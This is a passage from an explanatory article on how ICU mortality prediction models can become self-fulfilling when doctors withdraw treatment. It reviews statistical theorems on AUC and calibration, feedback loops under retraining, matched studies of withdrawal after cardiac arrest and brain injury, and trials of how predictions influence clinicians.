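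| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The ICU example belongs in the first row. If a hospital instead introduces a scarce treatment and gives it to patients with a good prognosis, those patients do better, the gap between the groups widens, and the higher AUC reflects lives saved. Nobody can use the AUC alone to tell these cases apart. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after its introduction focuses on predictive performance.

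"Harmful" here refers only to the predicted outcome, which in the ICU example is survival. Some of the 28 patients might have refused a life with severe disability, as Costa had, and the theorem doesn't account for such wishes.

### Calibration gives a warning that retraining removes

Calibration does change in the example. The model predicts that 70 of the 100 high-risk patients will die, and 98 do. A hospital that compares predicted with observed deaths will notice the difference, but many checks report only the AUC.

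A second theorem from van Amsterdam and colleagues explains why. Suppose a model is well calibrated on the old records and the hospital then uses it to treat one group and not the other. The model stays well calibrated only if each group's treatment stays the same or the change in treatment does not affect the group's outcome. So if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, using it has not changed how many patients in each group have the predicted outcome.

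A loss of calibration shows that something changed, but not what. If the model predicted 70 deaths and 98 patients died, the natural conclusion is that it underestimated the risk, perhaps because the patients were sicker than before or the model does not suit the hospital. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, but that would be a serious mistake here.

| | Before the model | First model in use | Retrained model in use |
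|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths per 100 high-risk patients | 70 | 70 | 98 |
| Observed deaths | 70 | 98 | 98 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Deaths that full treatment would have prevented | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The retrained model passes every check. It is well calibrated before and after its introduction because the hospital was already withdrawing treatment from the high-risk group when it collected the new records. The theorem compares each model only with the practice just before it, so this comparison misses the 28 deaths. A doctor who now tells a family that 98% of such patients die is describing the records correctly, but 30% would survive with full treatment.

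### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a model changes care, the changed care affects outcomes, and developers use those outcomes to judge or retrain the model. In a 2025 review, Balcarcel and colleagues distinguish positive loops, which result from self-fulfilling predictions, from negative loops, which result from self-defeating ones.

#### Positive loops

The review's invented hospital is an example of a positive loop. It denies ECMO to transplant patients because their predicted survival is 9%. After five years, the developers retrain the model on records that include the patients who died without ECMO, and predicted survival drops to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would never find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

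Not every positive loop ends at certain death. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of death with full treatment, every patient dies if treatment stops, and doctors withdraw treatment more often when the score is higher. Each new model then learns this risk:

next score = 50% + 50% × share of patients whose treatment doctors withdraw

In the table, the first model is correct because its developers trained it only on patients who received full treatment. The two columns show a weaker and a stronger response by doctors.

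| | Withdrawals are six-tenths of the score | Withdrawals equal the score |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% |
| After one retraining | 65% | 75% |
| After two | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| After three | 70.9% | 93.8% |
| Eventually | 71.4% | 100% |

With the weaker response, the score settles at about 71%. It is then perfectly calibrated, but it overstates the risk of death with full treatment by 21 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at the last few versions would think the model was stable and reliable.

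#### Negative loops

A negative loop makes a useful model look inaccurate. In the earlier example of 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, suppose doctors respond to a 70% predicted risk with more intensive treatment, and 45 of the high-risk patients die instead of 70. The model has helped to save 25 people, but its AUC has fallen from 0.81 to 0.72 and its predictions look far too high, so the hospital may well switch it off.

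Retraining causes a different problem. The new model gives these patients a 45% risk of death. If doctors provide the more intensive treatment only when the risk is above 50%, they stop providing it, and 70 of the next 100 high-risk patients die. The next retrained model predicts a 70% risk again, so doctors resume the treatment and the cycle repeats.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed such cycles mathematically. They assume that a higher score always leads to more action to reduce the risk, and that each new model perfectly fits the latest outcomes. If doctors respond strongly enough to small changes in the score, the scores from successive models end up alternating between two values. If the response is weak enough, the scores settle on a value that already includes the effect of acting on it. They also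 show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. In the ECMO example, a higher risk leads to less treatment, so each retraining pushes the score in the same direction instead of making it alternate.

A simulation with about 130,000 critical care admissions suggests that these effects could be large. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, and no updating method worked in every situation (HealthDay, 2023). The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the simulated doctors used the predictions to benefit their patients. The simulation is therefore evidence about negative loops, and does not show how quickly a model would deteriorate if doctors responded by withdrawing treatment.

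### Whether the theorem applies to palliative care prompts

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately kept their setting simple, and it differs from a palliative care prompt in several ways.

The assumption of a single yes-or-no feature matters least. Real scores take many values, but the AUC still cannot fall if every patient above a threshold dies after withdrawal, because every flagged patient then has a higher score than every survivor. The result is less certain when some flagged patients survive.

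The assumption about past practice is a bigger problem, because ICUs did not treat everyone fully before they had models. Suppose doctors were already withdrawing treatment from 40 of the 100 high-risk patients, without knowing which of them would have recovered, and all 40 died. Survival in that group would be 18% and the AUC 0.86. If the model led doctors to withdraw treatment from nearly everyone in the group, so that 2% survived, the AUC would still rise to 0.94, but the model would account for 16 additional deaths instead of 28. If the model made doctors more cautious and they withdrew treatment from only 20, six more patients would live than before the model, but the AUC would drop to 0.84, so a hospital that relied on the AUC would prefer the more harmful result.

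Doctors can also stop treatment for patients with a favourable prediction. The review *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage* points out that this makes a model's measured performance worse. In the worked example, 28 additional deaths in the low-risk group would have reduced the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66.

#### When a prompt seldom leads to withdrawal

Most prompts do not lead straight to withdrawal. But suppose prompts lead doctors to withdraw treatment from 10 more of the 100 high-risk patients, and three of those 10 would otherwise have survived. Deaths in the group rise from 70 to 73, and the AUC rises from 0.81 to 0.82.

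The theorem's warning still applies, since the AUC has improved while three more patients have died. In practice, nobody would notice the extra deaths, because in a group of 100 patients chance alone easily moves the number of deaths by four or five. A hospital would need about 1,800 high-risk patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 70% to 73%. Most ICUs would take years to see that many, and treatments and patients would change in the meantime.

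The second theorem also needs a different reading for palliative care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with stable calibration is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not affected the outcome it predicts. But a palliative care prompt has purposes other than changing mortality, so Keller's consultation can be useful even if exactly 70 of 100 such patients still die. If the prompt only starts a review, a hospital should hope for roughly unchanged mortality.

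Stable calibration is weak evidence of safety, because self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions can cancel each other out. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted 70% risk of death. The prompt leads some doctors to reconsider treatment, and they save 10 patients who would otherwise have died. Other doctors withdraw treatment from 10 patients who would have recovered. The group still has 70 deaths, so calibration and AUC are unchanged.

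## How many patients would have recovered if treatment had continued

Researchers have tried to estimate how likely patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment were to recover if it had continued. Their studies concern doctors' own predictions rather than a mortality model's, and most involve brain injury. They are still the best measure of how much harm self-fulfilling predictions can do, because the decision to stop treatment so often determines whether a patient with a brain injury lives. According to *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, about 80% of patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest are initially comatose, and nearly two-thirds die of the brain injury. Only a minority of those deaths are brain deaths, and most occur after doctors withdraw treatment. In some countries doctors rarely withdraw treatment, so researchers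 can also see what happens to similar patients when it continues.

### Signs of a poor outcome after cardiac arrest

Doctors who assess a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest look for several signs of severe brain damage. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* includes these:

- a recording of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) that is almost flat, or alternates between bursts and silence
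- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve in either arm
- continuous jerking of the body for more than 30 minutes, within the first three days
- pupils that don't react to light and eyes that don't blink when touched, at three days or later
- widespread damage on a brain scan

Doctors also measure neuron-specific enolase, a protein that injured nerve cells release into the blood. Each sign misses many patients who will do badly; absent eye reflexes identify only about 20% of them. Sedatives can also cause some of the signs.

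*The neurological phoenix*, a review of the 2025 European guidelines, explains that doctors should wait at least 72 hours, rule out other explanations for the signs, such as sedation, and predict a poor outcome only if at least two signs agree. Otherwise the prognosis is indeterminate and they should keep observing the patient. But in a German group of patients described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of those with an indeterminate prognosis.

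### Patients in Korea and Italy

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared patients from two international trials that allowed withdrawal of treatment with patients from South Korean and Italian studies where doctors seldom or never withdrew it. It examined 497 trial patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment more than 72 hours after a cardiac arrest, at least partly because they expected severe brain damage. The median time from arrest to withdrawal was 143 hours, about six days.

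To estimate what would have happened to trial patients if treatment had continued, the researchers paired each one, where possible, with a similar Korean or Italian patient and used that patient's outcome. The paired patients had the same number of guideline signs and similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from a patient, given characteristics such as age, the time until the heart restarted and the number of guideline signs.

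The table shows outcomes after six months. "Independent" means able to manage basic daily activities, possibly with moderate disability. The withdrawal rows show the patients matched to Korean controls.

| Matched patients | Number | Independent | Alive but dependent | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, treatment withdrawn | 133 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two or more signs, Korea | 133 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
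| Two or more signs, Italy | 69 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Any number of signs, treatment withdrawn | 298 | 0.3% | 1% | 98% |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 298 | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 166 | 26% | 22% | 52% |

Nobody with two or more signs regained independence, even if treatment continued. The same was true of all 413 such patients in the Korean and Italian data, including those without a match, so by the rule of three the error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.7%. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 23% of these patients would have survived with severe disability, so withdrawal shortened some of their lives. Some would have refused such a life, as Costa had, and others' wishes may have been unknown, as Duval's were.

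The result for patients with an uncertain prognosis is worse than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the 0.3% with 18% to 26% as if both described uncertain cases, but those percentages include patients with two or more signs. These patients made up about half of the matched group, and none of them recovered well. Among the other patients, 55 of 148 Korean controls (37%) and 43 of 94 Italian controls (46%) regained independence. Some of these controls had too few tests to show two signs.

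Continuing treatment also left some people severely disabled. In the whole Korean group, about three patients survived but depended on others for every four who became independent. A family that continues treatment when the outlook is uncertain therefore accepts a substantial risk of severe disability, which many relatives fear most, though doctors can still stop treatment later if the outlook becomes clearer.

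#### Possible bias in the matching

Matching can account only for what researchers measured. The score did not include whether a patient was still in a coma on the day of withdrawal, so a Korean patient who woke on day four could be matched to a trial patient who was still unconscious on day six. That would make withdrawal look more harmful than it was. The controls also came from observational studies rather than trials, and their cardiac arrests were less often caused by heart problems. Few controls resembled the patients whose treatment doctors were most likely to withdraw.

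The comparison could also underestimate the harm. Doctors who expect a bad outcome may treat a patient less intensively even where they never formally withdraw treatment, so some Korean and Italian patients might also have died for lack of treatment.

Lagebrant and colleagues adjusted the controls' results to reflect the mix of patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. They estimated that 17% to 18% of all those patients would have regained independence if treatment had continued. This figure averages certain and uncertain cases. The adjustment relies on the same measured characteristics, so it cannot remove bias from characteristics that were not measured.

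#### A German check

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. Most patients who recover well have woken by then or are about to. The researchers excluded patients if doctors withdrew their treatment in the first four weeks, and a third of the remaining patients had a good outcome after a year.

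| Signs found in the first week | Patients | Good outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 24 (45%) |
| One | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Two or more | 15 | 1 (7%) |

The one patient who recovered despite two signs had an unfavourable EEG and absent eye reflexes in the first week, but neither in the second. When the researchers used the latest results from the first two weeks, none of the 16 patients with two or more signs recovered well. That fits the Korean and Italian results, but with only 16 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%.

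Single signs were less reliable. Among the 29 patients who recovered and had their eye reflexes tested, five (17%) had absent reflexes in the first week. Most earlier studies reported no such cases. Staff checked the reflexes by hand, and an automated device might have made fewer mistakes.

Of the patients with no sign or one sign, 41% recovered well, close to the figures for the Korean and Italian controls. The excluded patients would not necessarily have recovered at the same rate. Goetze and colleagues compared 39 patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn with those who stayed in the study. On every test, the 39 looked at least as bad as the patients who later had poor outcomes. A statistical model fitted to the patients who stayed in the study was applied to 30 of the 39, and it predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of them. The other three had serious illnesses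 in other organs, which may be why doctors stopped treatment.

Doctors in these hospitals may therefore have withdrawn treatment mainly from patients with very little chance of recovery. But the treating teams knew the test results and could withdraw treatment after the fourth week, so the study reduces the problem of self-fulfilling predictions without removing it.

### Withdrawal in the first three days

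Early withdrawal is a particular concern because the guideline signs are less reliable then and many patients have not yet had time to wake. A 2016 analysis used records from a North American trial of resuscitation methods. Of 4,265 patients who survived at least an hour in hospital, 919 had treatment withdrawn within about three days because doctors expected severe brain damage. These withdrawals accounted for a third of all deaths in hospital.

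The researchers matched 916 of these patients to others with a similar probability of early withdrawal. Among the matched patients, 25% survived to leave hospital and 16% left with good function. Applied to the United States, the results suggest that early withdrawal might cause about 2,300 deaths a year, including those of nearly 1,500 people who would have recovered good function.

May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, a study of 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals. Doctors withdrew treatment from 459 of them within three days, and all 459 died. In the matched group, 21% had a good outcome, and the researchers predicted that 19% of the 459 would have had one if treatment had continued.

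Two similar results do not rule out a shared bias. The 2016 analysis had no detailed information on neurological examinations or later tests. If doctors withdrew treatment early from some patients because of an alarming scan or EEG, the patients matched to them were probably healthier, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the comparison group included patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment after the third day, and some of them might have recovered if it had continued.

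Waiting three days would not prevent every avoidable death. All 497 withdrawals that Lagebrant and colleagues studied took place after 72 hours, yet the estimated loss was about the same. Within that group, the later withdrawals were actually the more doubtful ones:

| Timing of withdrawal | Patients with two or more signs | Matched controls who regained independence |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 143 hours | 71% | 10% to 15% |
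| After 143 hours | 54% | 23% to 30% |

Doctors probably decided sooner about the clearest cases and kept watching the other patients, some of whom still had no more than one sign when treatment stopped. Waiting helps only if doctors use the time to gather evidence and are willing to continue treatment when the evidence remains unclear.

### What experts thought of the deaths

Specialists can also estimate recovery potential by reviewing patients' records. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 1,431 deaths at one academic hospital in Pittsburgh. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died from multiple organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors might have withheld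 treatments such as dialysis.

Groups of three or four experts from a panel of 38 met by video to review each case, including the original brain scans and EEGs. Each expert then privately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The scale had seven levels, from no chance to more than 50%.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All the experts |
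|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 deaths (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% is the share of cases in which at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. It does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these patients would have recovered. If each of the 913 had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have. In nearly half of all cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%, and in 36.2% they agreed that it was below 1%.

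Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off because clinicians in earlier research had considered it important, but many clinicians would want a lower one. In *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2019) asked 640 clinicians how often it would be acceptable to withdraw treatment from someone who might otherwise have recovered. Most (56%) chose an error rate of at most 0.1%, or one patient in 1,000. Palliative care clinicians accepted significantly higher rates, which matters when a prompt brings them into the decision.

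Current evidence cannot show that any test meets the 0.1% standard. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3,000 patients who continued treatment after a bad result, none of whom recovered. The Korean and Italian studies had 413. Stopping treatment can be reasonable even at a 5% chance of recovery, for the reasons Wilkinson gives.

#### Whether the experts were too pessimistic

The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates of the chance of recovery. They had also trained in a field where doctors who withdraw treatment don't find out whether their prognosis was wrong. Experts from the Pittsburgh hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did, perhaps because they shared its habits or because they knew its patients better.

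Other features of the study could have raised the results. A case counted if any one expert saw a chance of recovery, so the most optimistic expert determined whether it was included. The seven-level scale may also have encouraged some experts to use the higher levels. "Recovery" included patients who would leave hospital awake but dependent on others, a broader definition than the matched studies used for a good outcome.

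The researchers tested the panel by adding 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts their outcomes. No expert gave any of these patients a 25% or lower chance of recovery. This shows that the experts could recognise patients who were likely to recover, but not whether their estimates below 1% were accurate.

At least three-quarters of the experts' estimates were 5% or lower, whereas the matched studies suggest that 16% to 19% of patients would have recovered well. Part of the gap may come from differences between the patients studied, as many of the Pittsburgh deaths were from organ failure, but part probably comes from the methods. Experts could see warning signs in a scan that a matching score leaves out, so matching may give too high a figure. Experts may also underestimate how often patients recover because they have seldom had the chance to see it.

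### Head injury

Patients with severe head injuries can take much longer to recover, so early decisions are even more uncertain. Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes an analysis of TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centres. The researchers used data on 1,392 intensive care patients to model how likely doctors were to withdraw treatment, based on characteristics such as demographics, socioeconomic factors and the injury.

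Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 90 patients, after a median of 5.4 days. The researchers could match 80 of them to patients whose treatment continued. Six-month results were available for 56 of the matched patients, 31 of whom had died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence. In the group with the highest probability of withdrawal, nobody had reached that level by six months, but some had by a year.

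These numbers are small, and the missing follow-up data could have changed them in either direction. If the model did not fully capture how severe some injuries were, the matched patients would look too healthy. The study provides stronger evidence that some patients would have recovered than it does for how many.

UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a later study at a single Pittsburgh centre, followed patients for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by the end. Patients who recovered well often did not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury. Some later lived independently even though IMPACT, a standard prognostic model for head injury, had predicted a high risk of death or severe disability.

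UCSF's *Long-Term Prognosis for Some Patients With Severe Brain Injury Better Than Expected* (2021) describes a study of 484 patients with moderate to severe head injuries. Within a year, one in four of those who had been in a vegetative state knew who they were, where they were and the date. This figure does not directly estimate how many patients would have recovered if treatment had continued, because patients who survived to follow-up may have had less severe injuries than those whose treatment stopped.

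Many decisions to withdraw treatment come much earlier than these recoveries. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*, describes a study of 155,639 American trauma patients. Doctors withdrew treatment from 32,385 of them, half within 46.4 hours. The three strongest predictors of withdrawal were age, level of consciousness and the hospital's usual rate of withdrawal. Two patients with the same injury could therefore have different chances of survival at hospitals with different withdrawal rates.

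### Brain haemorrhage and early DNR orders

To estimate the effect of limiting care after a brain haemorrhage, researchers usually compare patients who had an early limit, such as a DNR order, with patients who didn't, and adjust for age and the severity of the bleed. If patients with a limit still die more often, the limit may have contributed. A 2007 study found that early limits on care predicted death independently of measured severity.

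Staff may become less willing to operate, treat complications or keep a patient in intensive care once there is a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. Studies that compare patients with and without these orders can exaggerate the harm, because doctors tend to write them for patients who look worse than their recorded measurements suggest. Such studies give weaker evidence about how many patients could have recovered than comparisons with hospitals where treatment routinely continues.

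Kusterbeck's study of 12,426 patients with brain haemorrhage comes closer to the use of mortality models because it examined the ICH score, a simple measure of severity. A high score was strongly associated with withdrawal of treatment, including early withdrawal. This does not prove that the score influenced anyone, because sicker patients would have had higher scores and more withdrawals anyway. The score's creators discouraged doctors from using it for bedside prognosis, and American guidelines advise against withdrawing treatment for at least the first 48 hours.

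### What carries over to general intensive care

A patient in a coma after cardiac arrest may have a stable heart and lungs and survive for months if treatment continues, whereas a patient with septic shock and several failing organs may die within hours despite every treatment. Withdrawing treatment would therefore cause fewer avoidable deaths among patients with septic shock than among the same number with brain injury, so the figures for brain injury cannot simply be applied to patients like Keller.

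However, mistakenly withdrawing treatment could do more harm to patients with pneumonia than to those with brain injuries. Survivors of a brain injury often have lasting disabilities, while people who survive pneumonia may keep their mental abilities, even though many are weak or ill for a long time. Intensive care doctors also often limit treatment on the first day, as in the Swedish units, though many of these decisions are to withhold a treatment rather than stop one.

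General intensive care also lacks an established equivalent of the two-sign rule. The nearest attempts were the APACHE II rules that Rogers and Fuller tested, and 31% of the patients who scored above 35 on admission survived. Doctors may have withdrawn treatment from some of those who died, so the share who could have survived may have been higher. A patient with a 70% predicted risk of death is much more like someone with an uncertain prognosis after cardiac arrest than like someone with two or more signs of severe brain damage.

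Graham cites studies of general intensive care, including one from 2003 on withdrawing ventilators, that found a strong correlation between decisions to limit treatment and a doctor's belief that the patient was unlikely to survive, for example with a chance below 10%. This supports the first step of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which expecting a patient to die leads doctors to limit treatment. It does not show how many of the patients would have lived if treatment had continued, because doctors' predictions are often right.

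Of the Pittsburgh patients, 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Half of the organ failure deaths occurred within 15 hours of the original arrest, which left little time to see whether treatment would work. The experts disagreed about these patients as often as they did about those whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. Even when a death looks like the direct result of disease, specialists may not agree that nothing more could have helped. But all of these patients had had a cardiac arrest, so the findings may not hold for patients with pneumonia or sepsis.

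In the international study by Martin-Loeches and colleagues, about 388 of every 1,000 ICU deaths followed withdrawal of treatment. If 1% of those patients would have recovered with continued treatment, roughly four of the 1,000 deaths were avoidable. The number rises to 19 at 5% and to 70 at 18%, the upper estimate from Lagebrant and colleagues. The 18% estimate is probably too high for general intensive care, because organ failure would have killed many of these patients anyway.

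Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing similar ICU patients in countries with different rules on withdrawing treatment. Israel is an obvious candidate because it bans withdrawing ventilation. Researchers would need to match patients by how their organs were responding on the day of the decision, and record which treatments doctors withheld. Otherwise, they could wrongly count an Israeli patient who stayed on a ventilator but never received dialysis as having died despite full treatment.

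## How predictions sway clinicians, and who makes the decision

A prediction can cause an avoidable death only if it changes what somebody does. A doctor who sees Keller's 70% might revise an earlier estimate, speak more frankly to her daughter, recommend stopping treatment, or carry on as before. Researchers have tested these responses separately, mostly with invented patients, and found that predictions change doctors' estimates much more reliably than their decisions.

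### Changed estimates

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists how long three hypothetical patients with advanced lung cancer would live. The oncologists then saw a prediction from an imaginary machine-learning model and answered again. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark they had adapted from a published prognostic index.

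| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| A comparison with their other patients, such as "poor prognosis" | 56.8% |
| A range in months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The researchers had centred the model's range on the benchmark, so any oncologist who copied the range scored as accurate. The experiment therefore measured how readily doctors adopt a number, not whether their judgment improved. They may adopt a wrong number too. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 140 radiologists who performed worse after seeing inaccurate AI predictions. The comparison alone had almost no effect, which suggests that a prompt reading "high risk" would influence a doctor's estimate less than one reading "70%".

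Doctors may also trust an algorithm more than a colleague. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, asked 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all in Britain, to estimate whether cancer patients would survive two weeks. The clinicians then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. All the second estimates came from the same prognostic tool, but the researchers told half of the clinicians that they came from another clinician. They measured the influence of this advice as follows:

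weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.44 for advice from the "algorithm" and 0.31 for advice from the "clinician". If Keller's doctor had first estimated her risk at 50% and then seen a prediction of 70%, these weights would give revised estimates of about 59% and 56%. The difference is small, and may be partly because the researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor or nurse. In Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou's *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022), family doctors judging the risk of cancer gave an algorithm and their own opinion equal weight on average.

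A trial now under way should provide better evidence about intensive care. It tests ProVent 14, the score that the palliative team consulted in the 2016 trial of family meetings. With or without the score, ICU clinicians predict whether a patient who has been on a ventilator for two weeks will die within a year. Syfrah lists a recommendation to move to comfort-focused care among the outcomes, so the trial will measure clinicians' decisions as well as their predictions. There are no results yet. PlainTrial's *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* gives a target of 238 participants and an expected completion date of June 2027.

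### What doctors say and offer

Thinking about a prognosis can change what doctors intend to say, even without a computer. Turnbull and colleagues tested this with 630 American intensive care doctors in *A scenario-based, randomized trial of patient values and functional prognosis* (2014). Each doctor read ten versions of the case of "Mrs. X", who was more severely ill in some than in others, and answered whether they would raise the possibility of withdrawing life support with her family. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups:

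- In the control group, Mrs. X did not want life support without a reasonable chance of living independently.
- In the second group, she wanted life support whatever her future abilities.
- In the third group, her wishes were the same as in the control group, but the doctors first had to record how well they expected her to function in three months.

Mrs. X's wishes made no difference to whether doctors intended to discuss withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, but recording a prognosis made them 49% more likely to intend to (95% confidence interval 20% to 85%). According to GeriPal's *Talking about withdrawal of life sustaining treatments*, the effect of recording a prognosis was not significant in the two scenarios with the lowest risk of death or the two with the highest. The effect was therefore concentrated among patients with an uncertain outlook, like Keller.

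This may have been an improvement, because doctors need to think about a patient's future abilities if she would not accept living dependent on others. But no group of doctors recorded a prognosis for a patient who wanted life support whatever the outcome, so the trial can't show whether recording one would also have made them readier to discuss withdrawing life support with the family of a patient who had clearly said she wanted it continued.

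Doctors behaved differently in a simulated meeting. Turnbull, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Documenting Prognosis on the Information Provided to ICU Proxies*, gave 116 intensive care doctors the record of a hypothetical man on his third day in the ICU. About half of the doctors answered questions about his prognosis. Every doctor then met an actor playing the patient's daughter, and two reviewers read the transcripts without knowing which group each doctor was in.

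| What the doctor did in the meeting | Recorded a prognosis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Told the daughter that her father was sick enough to die | 68% | 43% |
| Offered care focused entirely on comfort | 13% | 13% |

Of the doctors who recorded a prognosis, 79% expected the man to die in hospital, yet few offered an alternative to life support. A first meeting may be too early for that offer. The two trials also measured slightly different things, since a doctor can mention withdrawal without offering comfort care as a choice. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about studies in which doctors say what they would do. The 2014 result helped to inspire the prognosis question in PONDER-ICU, which had no measurable effect on real patients' care.

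### Changed decisions

The oncologists who revised their estimates hardly changed their advice. Before seeing the prediction, they recommended a palliative care referral in 69.9% of cases, and only one of the 153 answers (0.7%) changed afterwards. For advance care planning, 1.3% changed. But the experiment had little chance of finding an increase, because 94% had already recommended referral for the patient with a poor prognosis. Only 43% had done so for the patient with a good prognosis, but a favourable prediction was unlikely to persuade the rest.

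Doctors change their behaviour more when a prediction comes with a specific request. Cancerworld's *Machine learning mortality predictions boost end of life conversations* describes a trial with 14,607 cancer patients. On the morning of an appointment with a high-risk patient, doctors received a text message reminding them to consider a conversation about serious illness. Together with other prompts, these messages raised the share of high-risk appointments with such a conversation from 3.6% to 15.2%. The default orders that Parikh and colleagues tested in cancer outpatients had a similarly large effect on consultations.

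Predictions can also reduce treatment directly. In *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, a survey experiment, neurosurgeons were less likely to recommend surgery to remove a blood clot when they saw evidence-based risk predictions. Most still recommended it, and their own prognoses changed only modestly. Earlier research on head injuries found that doctors given computer predictions used certain treatments more for patients with a good predicted outcome and less for those with a poor one. If those treatments work, this pattern can make the predictions self-fulfilling.

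A prediction can also encourage a doctor to continue treatment if the doctor is more pessimistic than the model. *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners* argues that doctors use the IMPACT model too little, and that it could reduce unjustified hopelessness about severe brain injuries. A doctor who had privately given up on Keller might continue treatment after seeing that 30 of 100 similar patients survive.

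#### Noticing bad advice

Hospitals often rely on the doctor to catch a model's mistakes. Researchers tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The doctors chose doses of fluids and vasopressors for mannequin patients with sepsis, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and chose again. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones.

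Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the unsafe cases, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion, so about six of 76 might have gone ahead. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not spend significantly more time checking the patient's chart and monitors.

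This is only partly reassuring for mortality predictions. The unsafe advice consisted of extreme doses, which most specialists can recognise. A score of 70% for a patient whose real risk is 45% doesn't look strange, and nothing on the chart directly contradicts it. A doctor who gives the wrong dose may also see the blood pressure respond within the hour, but a mistaken withdrawal of treatment usually goes unnoticed.

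### Fair nudge or pressure

Some doctors object to prompts for influencing behaviour. PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care*, an article for intensive care doctors, criticises the default-order trial and PONDER-ICU as threats to doctors' independence. In the default-order trial, doctors who didn't want a consultation had to enter a separate order to cancel it and explain why in writing. In PONDER-ICU, according to the article, doctors who hadn't answered saw the question again each time they placed an order, and colleagues could read their answers. The ethics boards had waived informed consent. The questions also covered many patients whom doctors might not otherwise have considered for comfort care, including people in their fifties with a listed chronic illness who had spent two days on a ventilator.

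PulmCCM also suspects that the hospitals wanted to save money. Both trials used length of stay as their main outcome, and the foundation that funded PONDER-ICU aims to reduce "low-value care". The article adds that Atrium Health, which ran the PONDER-ICU hospitals, had filed nearly 2,500 lawsuits over patients' medical debts. The lawsuits are weak evidence about the motives for a trial, but the concern about using length of stay as the main outcome deserves an answer.

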